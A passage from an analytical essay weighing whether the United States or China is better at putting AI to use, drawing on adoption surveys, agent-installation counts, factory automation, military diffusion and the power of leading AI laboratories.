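Many people who accept that American models are better think China is better at using AI. Asia Times writes that America is building AI while China is deploying it. An August 2026 podcast by Patterson and Mallaby, two senior fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, is titled *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It*. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who studies China, said in October that China was many steps ahead in bringing AI into the real economy.

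A November 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval summarised in Russian, argues that the United States is better equipped than China to put AI to use. Chinese hospitals and local governments rushed to install DeepSeek in 2025, but many bought self-contained machines instead of connecting the model to their other software. Small hospitals often had no computer system that could supply the model with data, and some still kept patients' records on paper. In the United States, 95% of doctors use electronic records. American companies are also more than twice as likely as Chinese ones to use cloud computing, and the American market for business software is about ten times as large.

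The essay also blames central planning. The AI+ Initiative names global cooperation as a priority, so a local official who follows the plan closely might move money to it from healthcare, where AI has already proved useful. The essay argues that Beijing's support for chosen companies sustains weak products that other firms won't want to adopt.

Much of this evidence concerns the conditions for using AI rather than its use, and some of it is old. The comparison of cloud services dates from 2022, and a comparison of papers co-written by universities and companies covers 2015 to 2019. In 2024, Ding counted 159 American universities and 29 Chinese ones with a researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. The essay's similar count is 150 and 38, so on this measure China may be catching up.

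More direct evidence differs depending on whether it counts people or shares of the population. Microsoft estimated that 31.3% of working-age people in the United States and 16.4% in China used AI in early 2026, though the Chinese estimate is one of its weakest. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* uses Microsoft's earlier rates to estimate that about 58 million working-age Americans and about 150 million Chinese people used AI. A McKinsey survey from March 2025 found hardly any difference in rates of use, with 56% of respondents in Greater China and 57% in North America using AI.

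The same problem affects a popular example of Chinese enthusiasm for AI. In March 2026 there were 85,000 active copies of OpenClaw, a free AI agent, in China and 48,900 in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine*. China has about four times as many people, so the United States had more than twice as many copies per person. According to the Foreign Affairs essay, the excitement in China soon faded because of security flaws and disappointing results.

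Supporters of the usual view often have in mind technologies that counts of chatbot users leave out. The Stimson Center points to robotic arms, machine vision and autonomous vehicles. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that open models make it cheap to put AI into Chinese factories and logistics, which then generate real-world data. A writer in American Affairs suggests that Chinese leaders chose this route because they sincerely expect most of the benefits to come from applications.

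The United States probably leads in generative AI use per person and in office software, while China has more users and may lead in factories. Counts of users and robots don't measure how much output, income or health each use adds, which researchers would need to know to decide which country gains more.

### Power

Military advantage is the gain that matters most in the race view, and nothing like a consumer survey exists to measure it. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026), an essay posted by RAND in December, predicts that private firms and academics will make most of the important discoveries, and that these will spread quickly to America's rivals. The United States would then have only a short window to turn a discovery into a working defence or weapon. Researchers could in principle measure that window by comparing how long American forces and their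 rivals each take to adopt a new technique, but much of the information would be secret.

Some of the power also goes to companies. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the leading laboratories hold most of the ability to develop new models and most of the knowledge of their strengths and weaknesses, and that these laboratories increasingly rival states in power and reach. Nordhaus's estimate doesn't cover this kind of gain. A company could keep 2% of the money its model creates and still decide who can use the model and when.
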